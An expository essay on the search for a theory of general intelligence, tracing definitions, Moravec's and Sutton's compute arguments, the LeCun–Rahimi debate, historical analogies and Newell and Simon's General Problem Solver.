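# The Search for a Theory of General Intelligence, and the Case for Setting It Aside

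## What a theory of general intelligence would be, and why researchers wanted one

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, at a very wide range of tasks. People have it to some degree, but a pocket calculator does not, even though it beats anyone at long division. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that has this ability, normally at about the human level, though researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and have no agreed test. Since the 1950s, some researchers have looked for a theory of general intelligence, meaning an exact account of what it is, which they could use to measure it, design it or predict how a system that has it will behave. Others went on building AI without a theory, and some of them think the search is wasted effort. The disagreement has sharpened as neural networks, which engineers improved largely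 by trial and error, have come to do many of the things a theory was supposed to make possible.

### A program and an unfamiliar game

One example covers most of the vocabulary. The ARC Prize Foundation, an organisation that sets puzzles and games as tests for AI, builds small video games that nobody has played before. In the format set out in its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to work out how the game works and what counts as winning from what happens on the grid. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough that random key-pressing sometimes gets through it.

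A program can take the player's place. The program is then the *agent*, and the game is the *environment* it acts in. Training the agent also requires a *reward*, a number that records how well it is doing, such as 1 for finishing a level and 0 for every other move. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) explain that a number is enough because we can reward the right behaviour in a dog or a machine, even though we can't describe a goal in words to a dog or to most machines. The agent always has the same aim, to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment's designer can make that aim amount to winning a game or solving a puzzle.

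In most current systems, the agent contains a *neural network*, a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the colours of the 4,096 cells, applies layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear functions, and outputs one number for each available move. With random weights, the choice of move is random too. *Training* means adjusting the weights until the moves improve. A programmer defines a quantity L that measures how badly the network is doing. The computer calculates how L would change if each weight increased slightly (these slopes together are the gradient, ∇L), then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training consists mostly of repeating this step an enormous number of times.

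In the game nobody supplies the right moves, so L has to come from the reward. The mathematician Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a reward should make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment less likely. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error on that principle. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wierstra, Riedmiller and others, 2013) used a version in which the network estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each move. After a move, the reward received is added to the network's estimate for the new position. If the total is higher than the earlier estimate for the move, training raises that estimate, and if it is lower, training reduces it. Over many attempts, a reward at the end of a level raises the estimates for the moves that led to it. AI developers now use the phrase *RL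 environment* for a task world, together with its scoring rule, for a system to practise on. It can be a game or another task with the same parts, such as a programming exercise with automatic tests.

The 2013 team applied one network design and one learning method, unchanged, to seven Atari video games. The method was general in that sense, but whether the resulting agent is general depends on *generalisation*, which means doing well on cases unlike those seen in training. Atari agents turned out to be poor at it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games' memory to make the games simpler or to change details that a person would hardly notice. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents had come to rely on the position of the paddle instead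 of the ball. When the researchers froze that paddle whenever the ball was coming towards the agent, the agent played worse, although the change should not affect a player who is watching the ball. Across 17 games, every type of agent did worse on the altered versions, although one type stayed above expert human level on average. The 128 people recruited for comparison, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice each, adapted far better.

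Those networks were fairly small and had each been trained on one game, so nobody should judge neural networks in general by the result. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent on the foundation's unfamiliar games. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Generalisation comes in degrees, and a theory ought to settle how much of it amounts to general intelligence.

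### Three things that go by the name of "theory"

People who argue about whether AI needs a theory may mean different things by "theory". Some may mean a definition or measure, which is a rule for deciding whether any agent is intelligent, or how intelligent it is, regardless of how it works inside. Researchers could use such a rule to measure the game-player's intelligence, but not to learn how to write a better program, just as a beginner can't learn how to achieve checkmate from the rules that define it. Others may mean a recipe, which is a design with reasons to expect that a system built to it will be generally intelligent. Researchers could have a working recipe without a definition, but they would then recognise success only informally, or not at all.

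The remaining candidate is an explanation of how trained networks work. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such an explanation is emerging and propose to call it "learning mechanics". They describe a learning system by its architecture (the form of the network), its data, its task and its learning rule. Researchers can inspect all of these, down to the individual weights, but the theory is hard because they interact in complicated ways. A mature version would use them to predict how training will go, what the network will represent internally and how well it will perform. The field is some way from that. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs with a preface from 2020, lists a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning as future work.

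Even a good theory of deep learning need not involve the concept of intelligence. The same equations would apply to a network that plays a hundred games and one that sorts photographs of fruit. Only a definition of general intelligence or a recipe for producing it counts as a theory of general intelligence, and the study of networks and the study of intelligence could each advance without the other.

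### Early attempts to say what intelligence is

Psychologists studied the question before computers existed. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers still disagree about whether *g* is a real ability or a summary of correlations between test scores.

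Turing approached the subject through machines and offered no definitions. He remarked that settling "Can machines think?" by looking at how people use the words would make it a matter for a Gallup poll. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing offered this as a replacement for the original question, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough to leave an average interrogator no more than a 70 per cent chance of the right answer after five minutes.

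Turing's imitation game sets a standard of success without specifying how a machine should meet it. His ideas about building such a machine were separate and openly experimental. He proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind, educating it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He expected the machine's teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. He also deliberately allowed the game to include machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, so the test was open from the start to people building without a theory of intelligence.

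Five years later, four researchers were more hopeful that intelligence could be described. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The researchers listed language, abstraction, self-improvement and networks of artificial neurons among the topics, and wrote that the problem of such networks "needs more theoretical work". They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines, rather than the machines' capacity. If they were right, researchers needed a better understanding of intelligence before they needed bigger computers.

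The Dartmouth conjecture is weaker than the claim that a theory of general intelligence exists. It would be true even if intelligence consisted of fifty separate abilities, each with its own exact description and nothing in common with the others. A theory of *general* intelligence would need a single account that covers them all. The Dartmouth proposal also didn't define intelligence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this omission to the proposal's practical purpose, which was to raise money.

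Half a century later, researchers still had no standard definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70, about half of them from psychologists and the rest from dictionaries, professional bodies and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, while Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter thought much of the variety was only in the wording. They read most of the definitions as describing an agent that deals with an environment, has some goal and can adapt, and they condensed these features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

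Some of these differences are more than verbal, though. One psychologist in the collection counts knowledge already possessed as part of intelligence, while another calls intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult may depend on which definition we use. The same question arises if one program finishes the unfamiliar game in thirty moves at first sight and another does so after ten million practice rounds. Nguyen doubts that more effort would yield a universal definition and instead lists features, each a matter of degree, such as learning, planning, reasoning and efficiency. The list is sensible, but anyone who wants a measure must also choose how to weight the features. Without weights, the list cannot rank a system that reasons well and learns slowly against one with the opposite strengths.

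### What a theory was for

A theory of general intelligence would first define the goal. Nguyen recounts that, without a shared definition, early research groups each picked a capability such as reasoning or language and judged progress by their own standards, and what counted as intelligence shifted whenever a machine managed something new. Researchers still disagree about what counts. In September 2026, the science journalist Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI was describing AGI as imminent, or perhaps already here, with the release of Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had argued three years earlier that language models were already general. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI early on, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. These people could agree on every fact about Astra's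 performance and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Measuring progress is also difficult, because a single impressive performance is little evidence of general intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Human intelligence tests don't help much, since an IQ score only ranks a person relative to other people, and there is no stable population of machines to compare with. Even within one environment, a measure must weigh early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to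 36, but the explorer draws level at round 640 and then stays ahead. Which agent is better depends on how much one cares about the distant future, which testing cannot determine.

A theory might also guide design. If a mathematician can prove which agent would do best by a given measure, an engineer has something definite to approximate and can tell which shortcuts are promising before running the experiment. Simon and colleagues, who would like theory to matter, concede that it currently plays little part in the daily work of deep learning. Engineers can evidently design powerful systems without it, though it is harder to know whether they would have done so sooner with it.

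Finally, a theory would help researchers predict how systems will behave, which matters most to people concerned with safety. The Pong agent's score in ordinary play did not show that it was relying on the wrong object. Researchers found out by altering the game after training, and nothing was at stake. For *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, Nguyen argues that good test results cannot be enough, because one needs to know whether a system will keep to its intended objectives in conditions not covered in training. Tests also require an existing system, so anyone who wants to know whether a machine would be dangerous before building it must reason from something more general than its test results.

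These purposes do not all require the same theory. A definition would be enough to fix the goal, and might be enough to measure progress if anyone could compute it. Design requires a recipe for building the system. A theory of intelligence could provide predictions, but so could a theory of deep learning that makes no mention of intelligence, and its success would not vindicate the search for a theory of intelligence.

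Whether the search was worthwhile depends on what came of it, and four questions apply to any particular attempt. What were the theory's claims, and were they exact enough to be wrong? Did the builders of a working system make something different from what they would have made without the theory? Did anyone reach the same result by another route? How much work and computation did the theory take, and what other projects might the same people have pursued? The third question is usually the hardest to answer, since researchers read one another's papers, and an engineer can pick up an idea from a theory without using its theorems. For projects that did without a theory, the questions are what their builders relied on instead and whether the lack of a theory caused problems later.

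## The argument for doing without a theory

The claim that AI research can do without a theory of general intelligence can mean three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others. The mildest version is that building AGI does not require a theory. This would be proved if engineers who had no exact account of intelligence built a system that people accepted as generally intelligent. Researchers might disagree about whether a given system qualified, but they would know what kind of example they needed.

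Even if AGI can be built without a theory, it doesn't follow that looking for one is a poor use of effort. Engineers might succeed without a theory that would have saved them ten years. Showing that the effort is poorly spent requires comparing what the theorists produced with what the same people would have produced if they had worked on networks or training tasks.

The harshest claim is that the search for a theory has held the field back. A mathematician who works for thirty years on a definition of intelligence that nobody uses may have wasted the time, but has not slowed anyone else down. To show that the search slowed the field, a critic must identify a method that was available and would have worked, and give evidence that researchers neglected it because they or their funders were waiting for a theory.

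The full argument, that theory distracts researchers from building better networks and better environments to train them in, combines several authors' views. The roboticist Moravec (1976) comes closest to it in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He complained that many of the most influential people in AI wanted the field to resemble theoretical physics and search for the laws of intelligence, an attitude he called "unfounded and harmful". He wanted computing power and experiments instead, but did not discuss training environments. In a 2022 thread quoted in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote that solving the problems of scale, among which he listed "innovative data", would deliver AGI. He added that philosophy about symbols was not needed, though symbols are only one possible subject of a theory. The part about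 environments comes from work such as *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* and Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposes generating them automatically.

### Raw power and the bitter lesson

Moravec's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution has produced intelligent animals several times over, so intelligence cannot be extraordinarily difficult to build.
2. The computers of 1976 had about a millionth of the processing power of a human nervous system.
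3. On weak machines, researchers have to hunt for economical methods that may not exist. On powerful ones, they could try crude methods, compare the results and improve the best.
4. So the quickest way to AI is to get more computing power and experiment with it. Theory will develop faster that way too.

To compare brains with computers, Moravec estimated how many bits of new information each could generate in a second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and that each can change state a thousand times a second, which gives 40 × 10¹² bits. The PDP-10, a computer typical of the big AI laboratories, executed about a million instructions a second and chose each from about 2²⁷ possibilities, which gives at most 27 million bits. The brain's figure is about 1.5 million times larger. Moravec drew on the example of flight for the idea that crude methods should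 come first. With enough power "a shingle will fly", and people can best refine their aerodynamics once they have mediocre aeroplanes to learn from.

Moravec expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a human brain's computing power within ten years. Nobody had a machine with human-level intelligence in 1986, so he was wrong about the price, the amount of power needed, or power being the main thing missing. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), in a computer file marked with John McCarthy's initials, had already raised the last possibility. The commentator doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the power, and proposed a test. If computers lack only speed, a slow one should still get the right answer, but take longer. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to process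 one picture as fully as a person does. He had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

I find the check convincing against the idea that only computing power was missing, but it doesn't refute the argument about experiments, because nobody can try out a thousand vision programs if each one takes two days to process a picture. The commentator also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

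Sutton had more history to draw on in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which starts from the exponentially falling cost of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so researchers can improve a program fastest by building in their knowledge of the subject. But that knowledge complicates the program, and its benefits level off. Eventually someone with much more computing power overtakes it by using search (trying out many possibilities) or learning. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to find knowledge for itself.

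He gives four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once looked for edges and cylinders, but have since abandoned those methods for neural networks. The networks do keep *convolution*, which applies the same small filter all over an image and so builds in the human knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

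Sutton argues against building in knowledge of particular subjects, which a theory of general intelligence need not contain. He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, but he also objects that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works. An exact account of discovery would be what he is asking for. His examples are good evidence that developing theories of chess or phonetics was a poor way to get strong programs, but they have little bearing on whether developing a general theory would be.

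*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) rejects the cruder view that more computation simply means more intelligence. Naive brute-force search fails in virtually all domains beyond toy ones, including chess. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 30, and doubling a computer's speed barely extends its search. Progress came from searching better, for example by estimating how good a position is without playing it out. This correction is sound but compatible with Sutton's advice, because a network can learn those estimates. It also gives no special role to a theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, compared with a 1.5-fold yearly gain from better hardware, and they attribute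 the algorithmic gains largely to many small changes.

### Evolution, and whether people could read its algorithm

The shortest argument that a theory is unnecessary appeals to evolution. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, argues that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so producing intelligence does not require understanding it.

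The conclusion follows, but it doesn't establish how long the job takes. Moravec offered an explanation of how a blind process could do it at all. Suppose a design has 20 parts with two options each. Trying every combination takes 2²⁰, or about a million, attempts. If the parts form four groups of five, and each group can be perfected separately, the search takes 4 × 2⁵ = 128 attempts, plus a few more to fit the groups together. Evolution worked in such stages, from molecules to cells to organs, and engineers can do the same. This shortens the search only if each group can be evaluated before the rest exists.

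Selection effects also limit what we can infer from our own existence. A discussion of *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* points out that only worlds containing general intelligence have anyone in them to ask whether environments produce it. We would therefore find ourselves here whether intelligence was a likely outcome or a fluke. Moravec's other animals help with this problem, since we would be here to ask even if octopuses were stupid. He describes an octopus that, after long study, pulled the cork from a bowl to get at a lobster. The octopus lineage split from ours when animals had only a primitive net of nerves, which suggests that problem-solving evolves fairly readily. This is weaker evidence about the kind of intelligence needed for mathematics, which evolved once as far as we know.

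Even if evolution needed no theory to reach general intelligence, people might reach it faster by working out what evolution found. In Azerbayev's 2022 *A Dialogue on AGI*, the dispute depends on whether they could. Its two speakers disagree about the "legibility hypothesis", the claim that the human genome contains an algorithm for general intelligence that people could deduce and reproduce. Gottfried, who expects AGI to need a conceptual breakthrough, observes that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one photograph, while networks need millions of examples. Edmund, who favours large networks, replies that the comparison is unfair because the child starts with the results of millions of years of evolution, while an untrained network starts with nothing.

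Gottfried then cites the Python interpreter, a very complex program of about a megabyte that one person wrote. The genome is about two gigabytes, and only a small part of it is devoted to intelligence, so he argues that a whole field of scientists should be able to work out the algorithm. Edmund answers that the interpreter shows only how complex a program people can write when they choose which program to write, whereas evolution was under no pressure to make its algorithm intelligible. He thinks people could hardly ever work out an arbitrary program of that complexity. Edmund puts the chance of success at 1 per cent and Gottfried at 95.

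Edmund is right about the Python interpreter, but the genome isn't an arbitrary program. If evolution built in stages, its product should have parts that people can study separately, and Moravec reported that the few nervous systems then mapped showed "efficient, clever, assemblies". Even if the hypothesis is true, a theorist could define intelligence without deciphering the genome, or design a different algorithm for it. Gradient descent would also not necessarily find an illegible algorithm. Azerbayev uses the two percentages to show where the disagreement lies, and they aren't measurements.

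### Improving what one can measure

None of this explains why engineering without a theory has worked so well in AI in particular. Nguyen offers an explanation based on three kinds of rigour: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (tested scientific understanding) and operational (making systems perform reliably). In most engineering, reliable performance follows from scientific understanding, but Nguyen argues that in modern AI testing takes the place of that understanding.

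It can do so because AI developers use the same numbers to judge a system and to improve it. A team chooses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The team changes the network, the data or the training method, trains the system and checks the score. If the score goes up, the team keeps the change, even if nobody knows why it helped. Medical researchers can't work like this because they can't ethically try thousands of arbitrary treatments on patients, and engineers can't afford to build a bridge a thousand times. Meanwhile, each generation of AI systems has new abilities and new faults, so the theorists' subject keeps changing while they study it.

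Nguyen does not think AI has to be this way. Early symbolic programs followed explicit rules, so their designers could trace every step, and later statistical methods had a strong mathematical theory. Practice moved ahead of theory when large networks began to improve dependably with more data and computation, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws.

The loop still needs something to measure, and a theory might help provide it. A score can also rise for the wrong reason. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Progress may stall without a good score, and he suggests that AI systems remain poor at learning continually over long periods partly because the field lacks strong benchmarks for it. He considers making AGI measurable a critical bottleneck. His account therefore supports doing without a recipe for intelligence or an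 explanation of how networks work, but it gives a definition of intelligence a practical use. For alignment, however, he puts understanding first.

The entrepreneur and AGI researcher Voss, in *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*, thinks the whole approach will fail. He lists the successive additions to language models, including human feedback, document retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and ever more reinforcement learning, and calls them reactive fixes. He says each adds some functionality, but none supplies human abilities such as adapting quickly with limited resources. He wants designers to start from first principles. He contrasts a child, who learns language from a few million words on about 20 watts, with systems that need trillions of words and gigawatts.

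Voss is right that the child is far more efficient, although Edmund's reply about evolution applies here too. Recent work counts against his claim that the patched systems remain narrow. Genewein and colleagues list AI work from 2026 that includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. They also name weaknesses that would not surprise Voss, including continual learning and robust planning. But patching has already taken systems well past the point where he says it must stop, and he gives no argument that it can't fix the remaining weaknesses.

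### Steam engines and batteries

Both sides appeal to the history of technology. In December 2017, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded to a conference talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi had compared machine learning to alchemy (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the computer preceded computer science. He added that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) gives the further example of ships, which people improved for millennia before anyone wrote down the Navier–Stokes equations in the nineteenth century. It also gives an example in which the theory came first, since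 the satellite positioning in a phone would drift by about seven miles a day without Einstein's general relativity.

The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio prefers to compare AI to electricity. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) places AI somewhere between 1800, when Alessandro Volta described the battery, and 1864, the date it gives for James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. At this stage, people can build useful things but do not know why they work.

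| | Before the theory | The theory | After the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engines | Newcomen's engine (1712), Watt's separate condenser (patent 1769) | Carnot (1824), the laws of thermodynamics (about 1850) | Diesel's engine (1890s) |
| Electricity | Volta's battery (1800), telegraphs, motors, generators | Maxwell (1864) | Radio, following Hertz's experiments (late 1880s) |
| Computing | Mechanical calculators | Turing's universal machine (1936) | Electronic general-purpose computers (1940s) |
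| Satellite positioning | None | General relativity (1915) | GPS (first satellites 1978) |

The history of steam engines supports LeCun's argument. Engines had pumped water out of mines for over a century before Carnot asked what limits them. His work led to the result that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_h and T_c are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the limit is about 21 per cent. Engineers could have kept improving engines without this formula, but they would not have known how much improvement was left. LeCun's computer example is weaker, because Turing described a universal computing machine before anyone built an electronic one.

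Radio is the best case for theory. Maxwell's equations implied that electromagnetic waves should exist, and Hertz went looking for them. Tinkering with telegraph wires probably would not have led there as quickly. Poggio's other examples are more mixed. In CBMM's *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), a panel discussion at his research centre, he listed the electrical transformer among the inventions that came after Maxwell. But Michael Faraday had in effect made one in 1831 by winding two coils on an iron ring. Faraday had no complete theory, though he and others had found partial laws that were useful to engineers.

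A researcher named Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, objects that earlier engineering rested on natural science, so its builders understood the underlying mechanisms, whereas nobody understands large language models in that way. This claim is too strong for steam, because the builders of the first engines did not know what heat was. They did know about atmospheric pressure, which drove the piston in Newcomen's engine, and engineers working before a theory existed have usually had some relevant knowledge of this kind.

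The analogies show that people can build useful machines without a full theory, which supports the claim that AGI may not need one. They don't support the claim that theory is a poor use of effort, since theory proved very useful for both heat and electricity once it came. They also don't establish which theory AI lacks. Poggio and Gabrieli propose two principles. One is that the functions worth learning are built from a small number of reusable parts, which would explain why networks with many layers suit them. The other is that those functions give gradient descent usable signals to follow. They present these as foundations of intelligence, but the principles would mostly explain why deep networks can be trained, which makes them closer to a theory of deep learning. It is uncertain whether even that would help engineers. Lorenzo Rosasco, who works on learning theory and spoke on the same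 panel as Poggio, said that theory had informed the design of algorithms fifteen years earlier, but that he was not sure current deep learning theory was useful for deep learning.

### How large a distraction?

The best evidence that theory has held AI back also comes from LeCun. He says that machine-learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would converge. They turned instead to *convex* problems, in which the error has a single valley, so stepping downhill is bound to approach the bottom. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

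A claim of harm needs a neglected method and a reason for the neglect, and this one has both. But it comes from a man whose own method was neglected, and slow computers and scarce data would also have made neural networks less attractive at the time. More importantly, the theory being blamed was about learning algorithms, and nobody dropped neural networks because they failed to fit a definition of general intelligence. Rahimi wasn't asking for a return to provable methods either. He wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could follow what the experts were doing.

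A direct measure of how much effort theory takes up now would count the people, papers and money on each side, but the growth of mainstream AI puts a rough limit on the answer without such a count. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Suppose, for illustration, that formal theories of intelligence absorbed 1 per cent of the combined budget, and that this money went to hardware instead. Hardware spending would reach any given level about four days sooner, since ln(1/0.99) ÷ ln 2.5 is roughly 0.011 years. If the share were 10 per cent, the gain would be about six weeks. Money spent on theory can hardly be delaying AI much at present.

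Talent is harder to assess, because a few people can matter more than their salaries suggest. But theorists and engineers are not always different people competing for the same posts. Legg and Hutter, who defined a formal measure of intelligence, both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* and work at Google DeepMind, which trains some of the largest networks. Influence is even harder to assess. Moravec complained in 1976 that leading figures treated engineering with disdain, and that others kept quiet about the shortage of computing power for fear of losing funding. In a small field, a handful of such people could have done real damage. But Moravec's evidence is his own impression, and confirming it would take a study of what laboratories proposed and funders refused.

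Not all work outside the mainstream should count as theory. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who back alternatives to ever-larger language models, LeCun prominent among them. His alternative is another neural network design, which predicts compressed descriptions of the world instead of individual words or pixels. Like the builders of language models, he does not need a definition of intelligence to build it.

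Effort spent on environments carries the same risk of waste. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn such things on the job, as people do, this preparation is pointless. A critic who says theorists waste effort has to compare their work with what researchers would have done instead, some of which may also be wasted.

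## Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and Soar

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began the first sustained attempt to build general intelligence from a theory of it. They met in 1952 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where Newell was studying how air-defence crews made decisions. Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote a program to print maps for the crews' exercises. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a history of Newell's research by two of his collaborators, all three men learned from this program that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. Their program the Logic Theorist proved its first theorem on 9 August 1956, a year after the Dartmouth proposal.

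The Logic Theorist dealt only with logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted one program that would work in many subjects and also explain how people think. Their *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) said that such an explanation should predict how well someone will do on a given task, specify the processes involved and account for the incidental phenomena that accompany them. To identify those processes, Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems. People tended to choose a step because it would bring them closer to the goal, which the Logic Theorist's design did not capture. Newell, Shaw and Simon started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and the first report on it, Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, is dated 30 December 1958.

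### Means-ends analysis

GPS kept its method separate from the description of any particular problem. The method, means-ends analysis, has four steps:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Choose an operator (an allowed action) that would reduce it.
4. Apply the operator if the current state permits. Otherwise, make the missing conditions a new goal and go back to step 1.

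In the Tower of Hanoi, three discs sit in a pile on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the pile to peg C one disc at a time, using peg B when needed, and may never put a disc on top of a smaller one. In this example, the programmer has set GPS to treat larger misplaced discs as more important.

| Current goal | Most important difference | Operator chosen | What happens |
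|---|---|---|---|
| All discs on C | Large disc is on A | Large to C | Blocked; new goal: medium and small on B |
| Medium and small on B | Medium disc is on A | Medium to B | Blocked; new goal: small on C |
| Small on C | Small disc is on A | Small to C | Move 1; medium can now go to B (move 2) |
| Medium and small on B | Small disc is on C | Small to B | Move 3; large can now go to C (move 4) |
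| All discs on C | Medium disc is on B | Medium to C | Blocked; new goal: small on A |
| Small on A | Small disc is on B | Small to A | Move 5; medium can now go to C (move 6) |
| All discs on C | Small disc is on A | Small to C | Move 7; solved |

The shortest solution to the three-disc Tower of Hanoi takes seven moves. The puzzle has only 27 legal arrangements, so a program could also solve it by trying them all. With ten discs there are 59,049 arrangements, and means-ends analysis still finds the shortest solution, which takes 1,023 moves, without making a wrong move. In a 1969 book, George Ernst and Newell reported running GPS on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi and finding integrals.

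### What the programmer had to supply

GPS found those seven moves largely because of the order in which the programmer ranked the discs. With the opposite ranking, it would put the small disc on C first, then have to remove it to make room for the medium one. The programmer also chose the states and operators. Laird and Rosenbloom consider this one of the program's weaknesses, because a key part of solving any problem is knowing which aspects of the situation to include and which to ignore, and GPS never addressed that.

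Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, use another puzzle to show how much can depend on this choice. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a 64-square chequered board after two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed. Trying every arrangement would take what they call heavenly patience. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon did not know how a program could discover that it should think about colours, and they described the whole subject as "largely unexplored territory".

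Without a good ranking or a clever representation, a program had to search, and the work multiplied with every step, as it does in chess. With only three choices at each of 20 steps, there are 3.5 billion sequences to consider. Newell and Simon thought the task of intelligence was to prevent this exponential growth by using information about the problem, but they acknowledged their general techniques usually only postponed it. After twenty years of work, they could name few programs that performed at an expert level. The best known were Arthur Samuel's draughts player and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. Chess programs played like competent amateurs, and programs that had to see, hear or move around fell well short of people.

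Newell and Simon also wrongly concluded that brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess, and listed this among the important findings of the research. They inferred it from evidence that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches and that a master appears to rely on something like 50,000 remembered patterns. Deep Blue's victory, one of Sutton's examples in *The Bitter Lesson*, relied on brute-force search. Newell had nevertheless contributed to fast search himself. He had worked out that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess, and twenty years later this led to a chip for the HITECH chess machine that checked all of them in parallel.

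### The physical symbol system hypothesis

By 1976 Newell and Simon had a more general theory about what kind of system can be intelligent. A *physical symbol system* contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions. It also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. In a program for the Tower of Hanoi, one pattern in the computer's memory might stand for the medium disc and another for peg A, and an expression combining them might record that the disc is on that peg. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the system *interprets* such an expression by carrying out the process.

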